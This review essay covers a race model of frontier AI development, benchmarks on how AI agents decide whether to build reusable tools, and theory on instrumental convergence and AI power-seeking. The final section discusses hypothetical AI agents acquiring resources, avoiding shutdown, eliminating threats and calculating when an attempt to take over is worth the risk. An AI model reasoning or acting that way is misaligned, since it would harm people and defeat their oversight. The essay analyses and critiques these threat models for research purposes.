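The first model has a single developer and represents rivals only by a deadline. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same equation for the pace of capability but has three competing developers. Each reserves 5% of its compute for safety, chooses a constant share for research, and gives the rest to customers. Half of what is at stake is a commercial prize that a developer is more likely to win if it finishes earlier. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the stakes of all three. A developer's payoff doesn't include services to customers, so the model covers the reward for speed but not how much a developer would lose by neglecting its customers.

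The three developers finish in 18 months when they race. If a rule held all three to the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%. The 69 months is a result, but the 18 months is an assumption, because Gan adjusted how strongly the prize depends on finishing early until racing developers chose a research share of 50%.

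At a research share of 50%, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. The cumulative hazard is the risk added up over time, and it is 1.39 when the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Without the prize, a developer would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0075, even though it ignores the harm to its rivals. Competition for the prize must therefore account for most of its haste. This competition makes research worth more to each developer than to the three together, because a developer that improves its own chance of winning lowers the others' chances.

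The 69-month figure depends heavily on the equation for the pace of capability. Under the formula for T, finishing in 69 months requires a research share of only about 0.06%, roughly an eightieth of the safety share. No developer has worked with so small a share, and the square-root relationship may not hold there. Some experiments need a minimum amount of compute to run at all, so progress at that share could be slower than the equation implies.

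## Whether AI agents choose well between building and doing

An agent midway through a task usually has to decide for itself whether to write a script or continue by hand. Researchers have tested this kind of judgment in artificial games, ordinary programming, and simulated factories and companies. The most direct test is *AllocBench*, in which a model makes the same choice with and without having to write code.

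### The same choice with balls and with scripts

*AllocBench* gives a model 60 mathematical problems, one at a time. Each problem belongs to one of eight types, such as working out who remains when every sixth person in a circle drops out. The model can build at most three tools. A tool earns one point for the current problem and one for every later problem of the same type. Three common types appear about 13 to 23 times each, and the other five appear one to six times each. The model is told that there are eight types, but not which are common.

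If the model builds a tool as soon as it sees a new type, it may waste one of its three tools on a rare type. If it waits for the type to appear again, it loses a point but has better evidence of how common the type is.

The researchers presented the same 24 streams of problems in four versions. In the simplest, the types are colours of balls, and the model chooses whether to keep a colour or pass. The next version uses the real problems, but the model only has to claim a type, without writing any code. In the third, each claim must include code, although the score doesn't depend on whether the code works. In the last, the model has to write a working script and run it on later problems. The table shows how many of each model's tools it built the first time it saw a type:

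| Version | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured balls | 28% | 4% | 15% | 24% |
| Problems, no code | 33% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| Problems, code required | 99% | 92% | 85% | 39% |
| Problems, working scripts | 100% | 99% | 88% | 100% |

All four models usually waited when choosing balls and rarely waited when writing scripts. Mathematics alone made little difference. Three of the models changed their behaviour as soon as they had to supply code, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so only when the scripts had to work.

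The models' comments changed too. On the second ball of one stream, Opus wrote, "Still gathering information; too early to commit a keep." On the first problem of the same stream in the script version, it said it would write a script for that type of problem and didn't mention the limit. In another stream, it didn't mention the limit until it had one script left.

Opus built 71 of its 72 scripts at first sight. It could solve some of the problems by hand, but when the researchers used larger numbers to make that harder, it built all 72 at first sight. The figure for GPT-5.4-mini is less certain because it wrote only about 25 scripts in total, and none in 13 of the 24 streams.

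### What early building costs

Building when a type first appears can be reasonable. An agent that knows only that there are eight types might reasonably treat every possible mix of frequencies as equally likely. The researchers simulated 40,000 streams on that assumption. Building at the first appearance averaged 36.7 points, waiting for the second averaged 37.0, and waiting for the third averaged 35.5. These averages are close enough that even a slight difference in presentation could reasonably change the decision.

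Building early loses many more points in the benchmark's own streams, where it earns 34.6, compared with 43.0 for waiting until a problem type appears a second time. The researchers had made some types far more common than others, and had ensured that at least one of the first three problems was of a rare type. The models couldn't have known either fact. The results therefore show that the models decide inconsistently, but they are weaker evidence of how much building early would hurt performance in ordinary work.

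A further experiment with Haiku makes a stronger case. The researchers charged a stated number of points for each tool. Since a tool earns one point per problem, its break-even count equals the charge. At 10 points, a tool for a common type pays for itself and one for a rare type doesn't. At 24 points, almost no tool does. These are Haiku's average scores with up to three tools:

| Charge per tool | Best possible score | Coloured balls | Code required |
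|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.7 | 37.5 | 32.7 |
| 10 | 19.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| 24 | 0.1 | −33.4 | −38.5 |

In the version with balls, Haiku became more selective as the charge for tools rose. It kept a new colour at first sight 23% of the time when tools were free and about 5% of the time when they cost 10 points. When it had to write code, it built a tool at first sight at least 97% of the time at all three charges. Haiku could see the charge, so a planned trap isn't needed to explain that failure.

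But Haiku didn't choose well with balls either. At a charge of 24, it could have scored zero by never keeping a colour, but it kept at least one in every stream and lost 33 points on average. It lost only five more when it had to write code. Haiku had learned to wait for evidence before keeping a colour, but not to check whether any colour was worth the charge.

The harm from building early also depends on how scarce the tools are. With five free tools instead of three, Haiku scored 51.0 with balls and 51.5 with code. Most real agents have no fixed limit on how many scripts they can write, so an unnecessary script uses up tokens but doesn't prevent them from writing a better one later.

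Both GPT models ran with reasoning mode off because the interface the researchers used didn't allow reasoning and tools together. This applied to every version, so it can't by itself explain why the models waited in one version but not in another. However, in the ball version the researchers told them to think for a sentence or two before each decision, while GPT-5.6 Sol's script sessions contain no visible deliberation, so more reasoning might help that model. The Claude models wrote out their thoughts in every version and still built early.

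### Why having to write code might matter

The researchers suggest that the habit comes from training. Developers often train models to write code on large sets of unrelated problems, with a separate reward for each. A script written for one problem is useless for the next, so the model isn't rewarded for making scripts reusable. Some developers also penalise long answers, which may further encourage the model to solve each problem as directly as possible.

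To test this idea, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same coding problems. One copy would get the problems in random order, with a separate reward for each. The other would get them in streams where problem types recur and scripts can be reused, with one reward for the whole stream. If the explanation is right, only the second copy should learn to wait before writing a script. Comparing a model before and after its usual training in coding would take fewer resources but be less controlled.

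The researchers trained one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, but only on the ball version. Training cut the share of choices it made at first sight from 74% to 6%. The drop carried over to the same game with coins or arrows, but not to mathematics. There, the share went from 62% to 69% when Qwen claimed problems without writing code, and from 91% to 95% with working scripts. Chance could explain either change. Training also didn't clearly raise Qwen's score on the ball version, so waiting longer didn't mean it chose much better.

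This shows that a model can learn to wait in one setting without applying the lesson in another. It doesn't test the explanation, because the training never rewarded Qwen for reusing a script. Qwen also often failed to produce a valid response in the versions with mathematics, so its results there are less reliable.

### Rewriting scripts in ordinary work

Agents doing ordinary programming often make a different mistake. They write a useful script, then write nearly the same one again. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 attempts at 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, comparing Claude Code with Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler harness that works through typed commands. They counted a script as a rewrite if it had at least five lines and shared at least 60% of its content with an earlier one.

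| Harness and main model | Tasks with rewrites | Rewrites per task | Share of task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 0.4 | 1.0% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 51% | 2.5 | 9.6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M3 | 68% | 4.3 | 8.9% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 58% | 3.2 | 7.9% |

In one Claude Code task, the agent wrote four test scripts that shared 21 lines of logic, which accounted for 7.1% of the cost. Between 40% and 49% of rewrites came immediately after a similar script, usually because the agent rewrote the whole script to make a small change. Another 22% to 35% came at least six steps later.

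Most of the scripts that agents ran without saving were quick checks, such as printing the value of a variable. When agents needed the same check later, they had no file to reuse. Saved scripts were easier to reuse in principle, but agents had to remember, reread and edit them. Mini-SWE-Agent's editing commands gave little feedback and could fail silently, so writing a new script was often easier.

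The share of the cost that went to rewrites depended heavily on the harness. With Sonnet 4.6 as the main model in both, that share was about nine times as large in Mini-SWE-Agent as in Claude Code. Claude Code has better editing tools, and it instructs the model not to create files unless necessary. An agent's poor choice may therefore be due as much to its tools as to its model's judgment.

Some rewrites are reasonable, since repeating a five-line check may use fewer tokens than finding, reading and changing an old one. The cost shares in the table leave out the cost of reuse, so they are the most an agent could save directly by replacing every rewrite with a saved script. That maximum is only 1% for Claude Code.

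### Misjudging the work that remains

To decide whether to build a tool, an agent has to estimate how much work the task would take without one. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models estimate the effort a task still requires. The tasks included a box-pushing puzzle, web research, software repairs and warehouse management. The researchers let each model work without a limit, then replayed the record to the same model one turn at a time and asked it to give a range for the remaining effort or declare the task impossible.

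In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. The models that did the tasks well weren't necessarily good at predicting the cost. On software repairs, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 72% of tasks, but its predicted ranges contained the true remaining cost only 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 58%, and its ranges contained the true cost 44% of the time.

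This optimism can lead an agent to build too little or too much, or have no effect, depending on which token counts the agent underestimates. Suppose the agent in the file-renaming example thinks each file takes 1,000 tokens by hand instead of 2,000. It then calculates a break-even count of 67 files instead of 32, and misses chances to save tokens. If it instead halves only its estimate for writing the script, the break-even count falls to 16 and it builds too often. If it halves every estimate, including the one for running the script, the errors cancel and the count is still 32. Lin and colleagues measured optimism about finishing a task, not about building a tool, so their results don't show which error is more common.

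Models were also slow to detect failure. In runs that would eventually fail, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most warnings came in the last fifth of the run. An agent that is equally slow to abandon a failing script will use far more resources on its tools than expected, as happened with the robot programs, and may run out of tokens before it finishes the task, as some agents did in BOTTLED.

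Agents have similar problems on longer projects. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested a GPT-5-based agent on five research problems, with three attempts at each. The agent beat the methods supplied with the problem in only one of 15 attempts, and its progress levelled off after about nine hours. The paper lists impatience, poor management of time and resources, and overconfidence in weak ideas among the causes.

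### When growth has to come first

In the video game Factorio, a player gathers materials and makes things by hand, then builds machines to do this work. Research unlocks better machines but uses materials that could have gone into production. In *Factorio Learning Environment*, Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) told six models to build the largest factory they could in 5,000 steps.

Most of the models stayed with manual work or small, separate factories. Gemini 2.0 Flash made more than 300 wooden chests by hand over 100 steps. Both Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 could set up simple automatic production in exercises that required it, but they seldom tried when they had to set their own goals. At least part of their problem was therefore in choosing what to do.

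Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently invested in research. It began using electric mining drills at about step 3,000, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. The score adds up everything produced so far, so it would have risen anyway, and it grew more slowly after the drills (an average of about 50 points a step) than before them (about 67). Hopkins and colleagues nevertheless present the rise as a return on research. Claude had the highest final score, but it was also the best at building factories in the separate exercises, so the research may not have been the reason.

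The Factorio Learning Environment project tested newer models in September 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. For the first time, models completed some of the harder half of the exercises. But many carried materials by hand or stockpiled them in chests instead of automating every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro regularly wrote reusable functions for itself, but the other models rarely did.

The small targets may explain some of this. Typical exercises called for 16 items a minute, and the final test lasted only one minute, so a full production line may not have been worth building. The project's developers acknowledge that higher targets would make manual methods impractical. Until someone tests the models with such targets, we can't tell whether the agents were avoiding a worthwhile investment or correctly skipping a wasteful one.

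*Factoriax* (Beurskens, Tomilin and Simão, 2026) presents a simpler factory game in which manual work can't succeed. The player must make a rocket from 200 parts within 2,000 moves, and a mining machine extracts ore three times as fast as the player. A fixed program that starts by placing mining machines completed all 16 maps. An agent trained by trial and error, without a language model, never completed the game. It learned to build machines and place them on the map, but not to arrange them into a working production line.

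Researchers use simulated companies to test whether language models can spend money now to earn more later. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) gave each model $1 million and 500 simulated days to run a software company that started with no customers. Product research, advertising and extra capacity all cost money before they bring in revenue. The score is the cash left at the end. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended their best run with more than $1 million, and a program that followed fixed rules beat them all.

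The models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 began cutting spending early to preserve its cash. Opus 4.8 tried many things at first and gained more customers than Fable 5, but became passive once it had built up some cash. By the middle of the simulation, it had no customers left. Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base throughout and was still adjusting its strategy late in the run. The two Opus models seem to have stopped investing much too soon.

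*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how models choose between gathering information and funding growth. The model acts as finance chief of a simulated company, and each month it can update the accounts, try to raise money or do nothing. Without current accounts, it may misjudge how much money the company needs. But if it waits too long to raise money, the company may run out, because new funds take one to six months to arrive. Across 11 models, only 16% of runs kept the company solvent for all 132 months. A model with 9 billion parameters did significantly better than one with 397 billion.

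More recent models also manage simulated companies, though we can learn less about investment from the results. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents run the farms, roasters and shops of a coffee supply chain for 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. Profits in all these simulations also depend on pricing, negotiation and forecasting, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean the agent invested badly.

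Agents can succeed at a large investment when someone else has decided that they should make it. In *Build, Don't Play* (2026), research agents spent 20 days building a simulator of the game Hearthstone Battlegrounds and a program that plays it as well as the best players on the live server. The same models played much worse, and too slowly for a live game, when the researchers asked them to choose moves directly. Building was clearly the better approach, but the agents didn't have to work that out.

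### Helping agents decide

*AllocBench* proposes having one agent decide which task types deserve a tool, as in the version without code, and another write the tools. In that version, Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol never built a tool the first time a type appeared. If the deciding agent always built at the second appearance and every script worked, the earlier simulation suggests a gain of about eight points per stream. The paper doesn't test this, and it may not suit every model. GPT-5.4-mini made no claims in 17 of the 24 streams without code, so as the deciding agent it would often leave useful tools unbuilt.

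Deciding whether to build a tool may not require a language model. Ordinary software could count how often each type of task appears and request a tool the second time, or apply the ski-rental rule to the tokens used so far. A model would still have to recognise which tasks belong together, but the models in *AllocBench* did this fairly well. Only 22 of their 478 attempts to reuse a script involved the wrong type of problem. The success of fixed rules in *CEO-Bench* and *Factoriax* is also encouraging, although someone has to understand the setting well enough to write them.

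A user can also tell the agent how much work to expect. In *AllocBench*, an agent that knew which three task types were common could score about 50 points, compared with 43 for one that waited for each type to recur. But a number in the prompt may not be enough, since Haiku knew what each tool would cost and still built tools the first time it saw a task type when it had to write code. It may be safer to give the expected demand to the agent or program that decides whether to build, before any coding begins.

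Showing an agent its budget has had mixed results. *AllocBench* reports that Liu and colleagues (2025) made web-search agents more cost-efficient by adding a budget tracker to the prompt. But the models in *AllocBench* made poor choices even though they could see how many tools they had left, and so did the models tested by Lin and colleagues, which received a running total of what they had used.

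Acting on the agent's own warnings can help more. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would save 28 to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks at 10,000 tokens each and 60 succeed. If early stopping halves the tokens used in the 40 failures but loses three successes, it saves 200,000 tokens, which is worthwhile if each lost success is worth less than about 67,000 tokens.

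Training can improve these warnings. Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to judge whether it could still finish the box-pushing puzzle, which raised its accuracy from about 26% to 90%. Even after further training, its ranges for the remaining cost were right only 47% of the time. On a different kind of task, trained models scored only 17 to 36% as high as on the original one. Training on one task may therefore not be enough for others, as with Qwen and the coloured balls.

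General written advice worked better than narrow rules in ordinary programming. Hu and colleagues wrote seven principles, including one to save scripts and revise them instead of writing similar new ones. The principles clearly reduced cost in six of eight combinations of agent and task set, by 8 to 42%. When agents wrote their own advice from past runs, they produced 23 to 41 rules, many of them about specific problems such as punctuation in commands. Those rules clearly reduced cost in only three combinations, by 9 to 22%.

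The principles also told agents not to reread files or repeat tests needlessly, so script reuse accounts for only part of the savings. When Claude Code worked on the more expensive set of tasks, rewrites fell by 89%, but total cost fell by only 1.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Reducing one kind of waste can raise the total cost. Hu and colleagues also gave agents CodeGraph, a tool that finds related pieces of code. With Claude Code, the tool cut needless rereading by more than 75%, but the cost per task rose by 8% on one set of tasks and 12% on the other. Only the second rise was clearly beyond chance. Each CodeGraph search returned 8 to 17 times as much text as an ordinary one, and the main model ran searches that it had previously passed to a cheaper model.

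## Goal size and the acquisition of resources and power

Several of the agents in these simulations invested too little to do well. Writers on AI safety have long worried that a capable agent with a large enough goal would do the opposite and acquire money, computers and influence far beyond what anyone intended. Their reasoning resembles the break-even count. If a big job justifies writing a script, a much bigger one might justify building a data centre, or gaining control over the people who could switch the agent off.

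### Resources as a means to most ends

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps to reach a further goal. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, have reason to acquire resources, protect themselves and keep their goals unchanged. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some instrumental goals make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes survival, stable goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

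Bostrom's best-known example is an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would make more of them with more metal, energy and factories, and fewer if someone switched it off. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a system that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the Earth into computers to search for a proof. Either system could harm people without being hostile to them, because it could use the land, energy and matter that people depend on.

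Later writers often put the argument in terms of power, which covers most of Bostrom's list. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, so an AI system with harmful objectives will generally have reason to gain and keep it, other things being equal.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the claim about resources into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Its universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. The agent scores each region's final state, adds up the scores, and follows the plan with the highest total.

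An agent that doesn't care at all what happens in one region, perhaps the one where people live, may still act there to get resources for use elsewhere. In the model, a "cheap lunch" is a series of such actions that needs some resources to start with but returns at least as much as it uses. Building solar panels is an example, since it takes energy that the panels later return. In terms of the break-even count, a cheap lunch is an investment that recovers the resources used to set it up.

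Let u be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without this one's resources, and v a total that it can reach with resources from a cheap lunch there. If v is greater than u, every best plan takes resources from the region. The same holds for an agent that cares somewhat about the region, as long as

v > u + Δ,

where Δ is the difference between the region's best and worst possible scores. If u is 100, v is 130 and Δ is 20, the agent takes the resources. If Δ is 40, the theorem no longer guarantees that it will, though it still might.

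Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which every region is a row of bits, each 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and switching a bit between 0 and 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about region A, which holds ten 0s, but not about region H, which holds ten bits in a pattern that people like. If it left H alone, it would have to burn five of A's bits to switch the other five, for a score of 5. If it burned all of H, it could switch all ten of A's bits and score 10.

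An agent that cares about H won't necessarily protect it. If the agent also values 1s in H, it destroys the pattern of H's bits, either by turning them into 1s or by burning them. People would be safe only if the agent valued roughly what they value.

The size of the goal matters even here. The proof that the agent burns almost all the bits in H assumes that the other regions contain at least as many 0s as H has bits. If A held only three 0s, three units of energy would be enough to achieve the goal. The agent would then have no reason to burn the other seven bits in H, but also no reason to spare them, because burning them would not hinder its goal.

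The model leaves out many of the limits on real investment. Only the final state counts, so the agent can spend as long as it likes gathering resources. It also knows exactly what each action will do, and the model treats other agents only as predictable parts of a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the results may be a poor guide to what an agent with limited knowledge would find a way to do.

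They use the model to answer critics who expect AI systems to trade with people or ignore them. An agent in the model trades only while trade yields more than taking resources by force. Finding more energy elsewhere wouldn't be enough to keep it away from Earth, because it can use both sources. They point out that a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds around 100 million joules in living matter. Both replies assume the agent's goal is so large that it can use everything it can get.

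### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. A number γ, the discount rate, sets how much it cares about the future: a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now. For a given set of rewards R, let V* be the largest discounted total the agent can collect starting from state s. The power of that state is

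POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over many possible sets of rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 0.5, the average reward. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks, the power is 0.67, the average of the higher of the two rewards. With n states to choose from, the power is n/(n + 1), which is 0.9 for nine states and 0.99 for 99. Power in this sense therefore rises a lot with the first few options and very little after that.

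The discount rate determines how long a detour the agent should make for more options. Suppose it can stay in a state worth 0.5 a step, or spend d steps earning nothing to reach nine states, the best of which is worth 0.9. The detour is worthwhile if

γ^d × 0.9 > 0.5.

The agent should accept a detour of up to 5 steps when γ is 0.9 and up to 58 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 1, only its average long-run reward matters, so no finite detour is too long. A high γ therefore has much the same effect as a long reuse horizon.

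Turner and colleagues also prove that having more options tends to be best. Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of ten states, each with a different reward, and one of those states is being switched off. Being switched off has the highest reward in only a tenth of the possible ways to assign the ten rewards to the states. In the other nine-tenths, an agent with γ = 1 would avoid it. More generally, if one part of an environment contains a copy of all the options in another part, the part with more options is best under at least as many assignments of the rewards as the other part.

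These results apply to perfect decisions in environments with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. They concern options and survival. On resources, the authors only conjecture that when γ is close to 1, agents following the best plans tend to accumulate them at other agents' expense. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most sets of rewards.

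### How much an agent would acquire

These theorems show when an agent has some reason to acquire resources or keep its options open, but not how much it should acquire. For a modest task, it should often acquire nothing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own intelligence would only delay the delivery. For larger tasks, the best investment grows with the amount of work, whether proportionally, with its square root or more slowly, but remains finite.

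When a goal has no natural end, how long to keep investing depends on the deadline. Suppose a player of the fixed-price cookie game wants as many unspent cookies as possible by a deadline. Each item takes ten time units to earn back its price, so the player should keep buying until ten time units remain. The player therefore spends half the time buying if the deadline is 20, and 99% of it if the deadline is 1,000. Without a deadline, the player never has a reason to stop buying.

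Richard Ngo argues in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) that instrumental convergence leads to dangerous influence-seeking only if an agent's final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from influence, and if the agent pursues influence even when this leads to extreme outcomes. Carlsmith makes the related point in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that a system with modest goals has less to gain from taking power, and so less reason to accept the risks of trying.

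A goal's size depends on how much work it takes, so a short request can still be a large goal. Minsky's system had to produce only one proof, but nobody knew how much searching that would require. A goal can also be modest at any moment but never end. If an agent is told to keep a website online, the task has no end date, and the agent could always add another backup server.

### Making sure of a finished goal

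Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a fixed target may not limit how many resources an AI acquires. Suppose an AI must make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. If it cares only about the chance of having succeeded, it always has a reason to count and inspect them again, and to build better equipment for doing so.

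The argument depends on checking being free. Suppose the agent starts with a 10% chance of having failed, and each check halves whatever chance remains. The nth check then raises the chance of success by 0.1/2ⁿ. If success is worth V and a check costs k, another check is worthwhile only while

V × 0.1 / 2ⁿ > k.

If V is $100 and k is 10 cents, the agent should stop after six checks. If success is worth $1 million and k is unchanged, it should stop after 19. Making success ten thousand times as valuable only about triples the number of checks.

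Reducing the risk of failure may be more expensive than this. Suppose spending I on equipment divides the chance of failure by 1 + I/s. The agent then minimises I + V × 0.1 / (1 + I/s), which has the same form as the smooth model of preparation, except that the expected loss from failure replaces the cost of the work. If s is $10, the agent should spend nothing on equipment when success is worth $100, and $990 when it is worth $1 million. The spending grows roughly with the square root of the stakes, but even at $1 million it is only about 0.1% of them.

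Delay has a similar effect. If effort carries no penalty but each check delays the paperclips enough to make them 1% less valuable, the agent should stop after three checks.

The risk of being stopped can limit even an agent that gives no weight to effort or time. Suppose each expansion of its checking equipment carries a 0.1% chance that people notice, switch the agent off and melt down the paperclips. The sixth expansion adds 0.16 percentage points to the chance of success and the seventh adds 0.08, so the agent should stop after six. As the agent becomes more confident of success, it has less to gain from expanding further, so even a smaller risk can outweigh the benefit.

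But this limit applies only if people can undo the finished work. If they can switch the agent off but would leave the paperclips alone, being stopped only prevents the agent's remaining checks, so it should keep checking. An agent that expects interference might also acquire power to prevent it, and Bostrom mentions eliminating potential threats as a possible instrumental goal. This helps only if the attempt is less risky than the interference it would prevent.

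A fixed target is therefore a safeguard only when combined with something else, such as a penalty for effort that the agent itself takes into account. The operator's token bill doesn't count unless the agent has a reason to keep it low. Another approach is to have the agent stop at a set level of confidence, say 99%. The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 that agents could accept any plan that is good enough, rather than look for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is safe on its own, because building a second, powerful agent that does maximise the chance of success would also count as good enough.

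### From usefulness to pursuit

A person could use a billion dollars for almost anything, but most people don't try to become billionaires because it would take time they would rather spend on other things, and they would probably fail. Gallow uses this example to distinguish the claim that having resources would help with most goals from the claim that pursuing them would be rational for most agents. Bostrom's argument requires the second claim, which depends on costs, risks and alternatives as well as benefits.

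To test it, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two one-off actions. Gallow finds only three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. In many simple cases, it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. It also tends to choose actions that leave it more choices later. For example, if it can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others on later days, it will wait 90% of the time, because today's prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being its favourite.

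A bias toward more choices differs from a bias toward survival or resources. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so the random agent is biased toward playing. When a reader of an online draft asked about plans for gaining power, Gallow replied that two of the biases conflict. There are more plans of this kind because power opens up further choices, but their results are less predictable.

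Gallow adds that an action can be very unlikely even when there is a bias toward it. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either.

One can object to how Gallow defines outcomes. Most of the analysis treats the way an agent reaches an outcome as part of the outcome, and draws the agent's desire for each outcome separately. An agent's desire for paperclips made with a small factory is therefore unrelated to its desire for the same paperclips made with a large one. If desires work like that, resources can't be a general means to anything. Gallow defends the assumption by arguing that real agents may care about what they do along the way. For example, an agent absorbed in calculating the digits of π might not want to interrupt its work to gather resources. But people usually give agents goals that several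 methods could achieve, and they care much more about the result than the method.

Gallow gives even odds between two one-off actions, whether or not an outcome includes how the agent reached it. But resources matter mostly for what the agent can do after it has them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says an argument for catastrophe must show that many agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded, not just that they would pursue some power. He could use more money, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Showing that an AI system's values differ from ours isn't enough either, since a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous.

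Thorstad also criticises counting how many sets of rewards favour an action. Suppose a designer replaces the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and there are nine others, shuffling the rewards among all the states puts the best one in Dreamland 92% of the time. By the same reasoning used to predict that agents will resist being switched off, most agents should now go to Dreamland. One could answer that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland's states, but that would mean counting states isn't a good way to predict behaviour.

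Shuffling rewards also doesn't show how likely an agent is to have a particular set of values. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Training similarly makes some values much more likely than others.

These are strong objections to predictions based on counting, but they have less force against Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result, which applies to a single agent with a known goal and requires no counting. If a region's resources would help that agent achieve its goal, and the gain outweighs whatever it cares about there, it takes them. Thorstad's scruples about robbery correspond to a large Δ. The disagreement is then mainly about how much weight trained agents will give to people's interests, compared with how much taking over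 could advance the agents' goals.

Thorstad is optimistic about this, partly because language models understand ordinary morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused and gave sensible reasons. The answer shows that the model recognised the problem, but an agent's answer about an imaginary case is limited evidence of how it will act when following a rule would hinder its task.

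### When power is worth a gamble

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis. He treats power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first over the other. If the first position widens the range in every direction, as money, energy or compute might, the agent is virtually certain to choose it. Tarsney's outcomes, unlike most of Gallow's, needn't include how the agent reached them, so two positions can offer the same outcome.

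Real choices rarely fit these conditions, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. The better position depends on how easy the agent is to please:

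| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can raise one outcome to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with every outcome but one | 100% chance of satisfaction | 92% |
| Satisfied with only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

Tarsney proves that if we know nothing about agents' goals, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict their choices. An agent with a modest goal is usually easy to satisfy, so it mainly wants protection against failure, while an agent with an ambitious goal wants the power to bring about something unlikely.

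The ranking problem largely disappears when an agent can reach absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no position is better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about AI systems with a good chance of gaining such power than about those in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking power is risky.

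Goal size affects how likely an attempt to gain power must be to succeed before an agent should try it. Suppose that without seeking power, an agent can achieve a share u of the maximum possible value of its goal. If it seeks near-absolute power, it achieves nearly all of that value if it succeeds and none if it fails. An agent that cares only about its goal should try if its chance of success is greater than u. If it is already 99% sure of finishing a modest task, it should try only if its plan is more than 99% reliable. If it wants as many paperclips as possible and could peacefully make 1% of the possible total, any chance above 1% is enough. This also weakens Bostrom's argument about fixed targets, since an agent that has nearly finished its task should reject all but the most reliable plans to take over.

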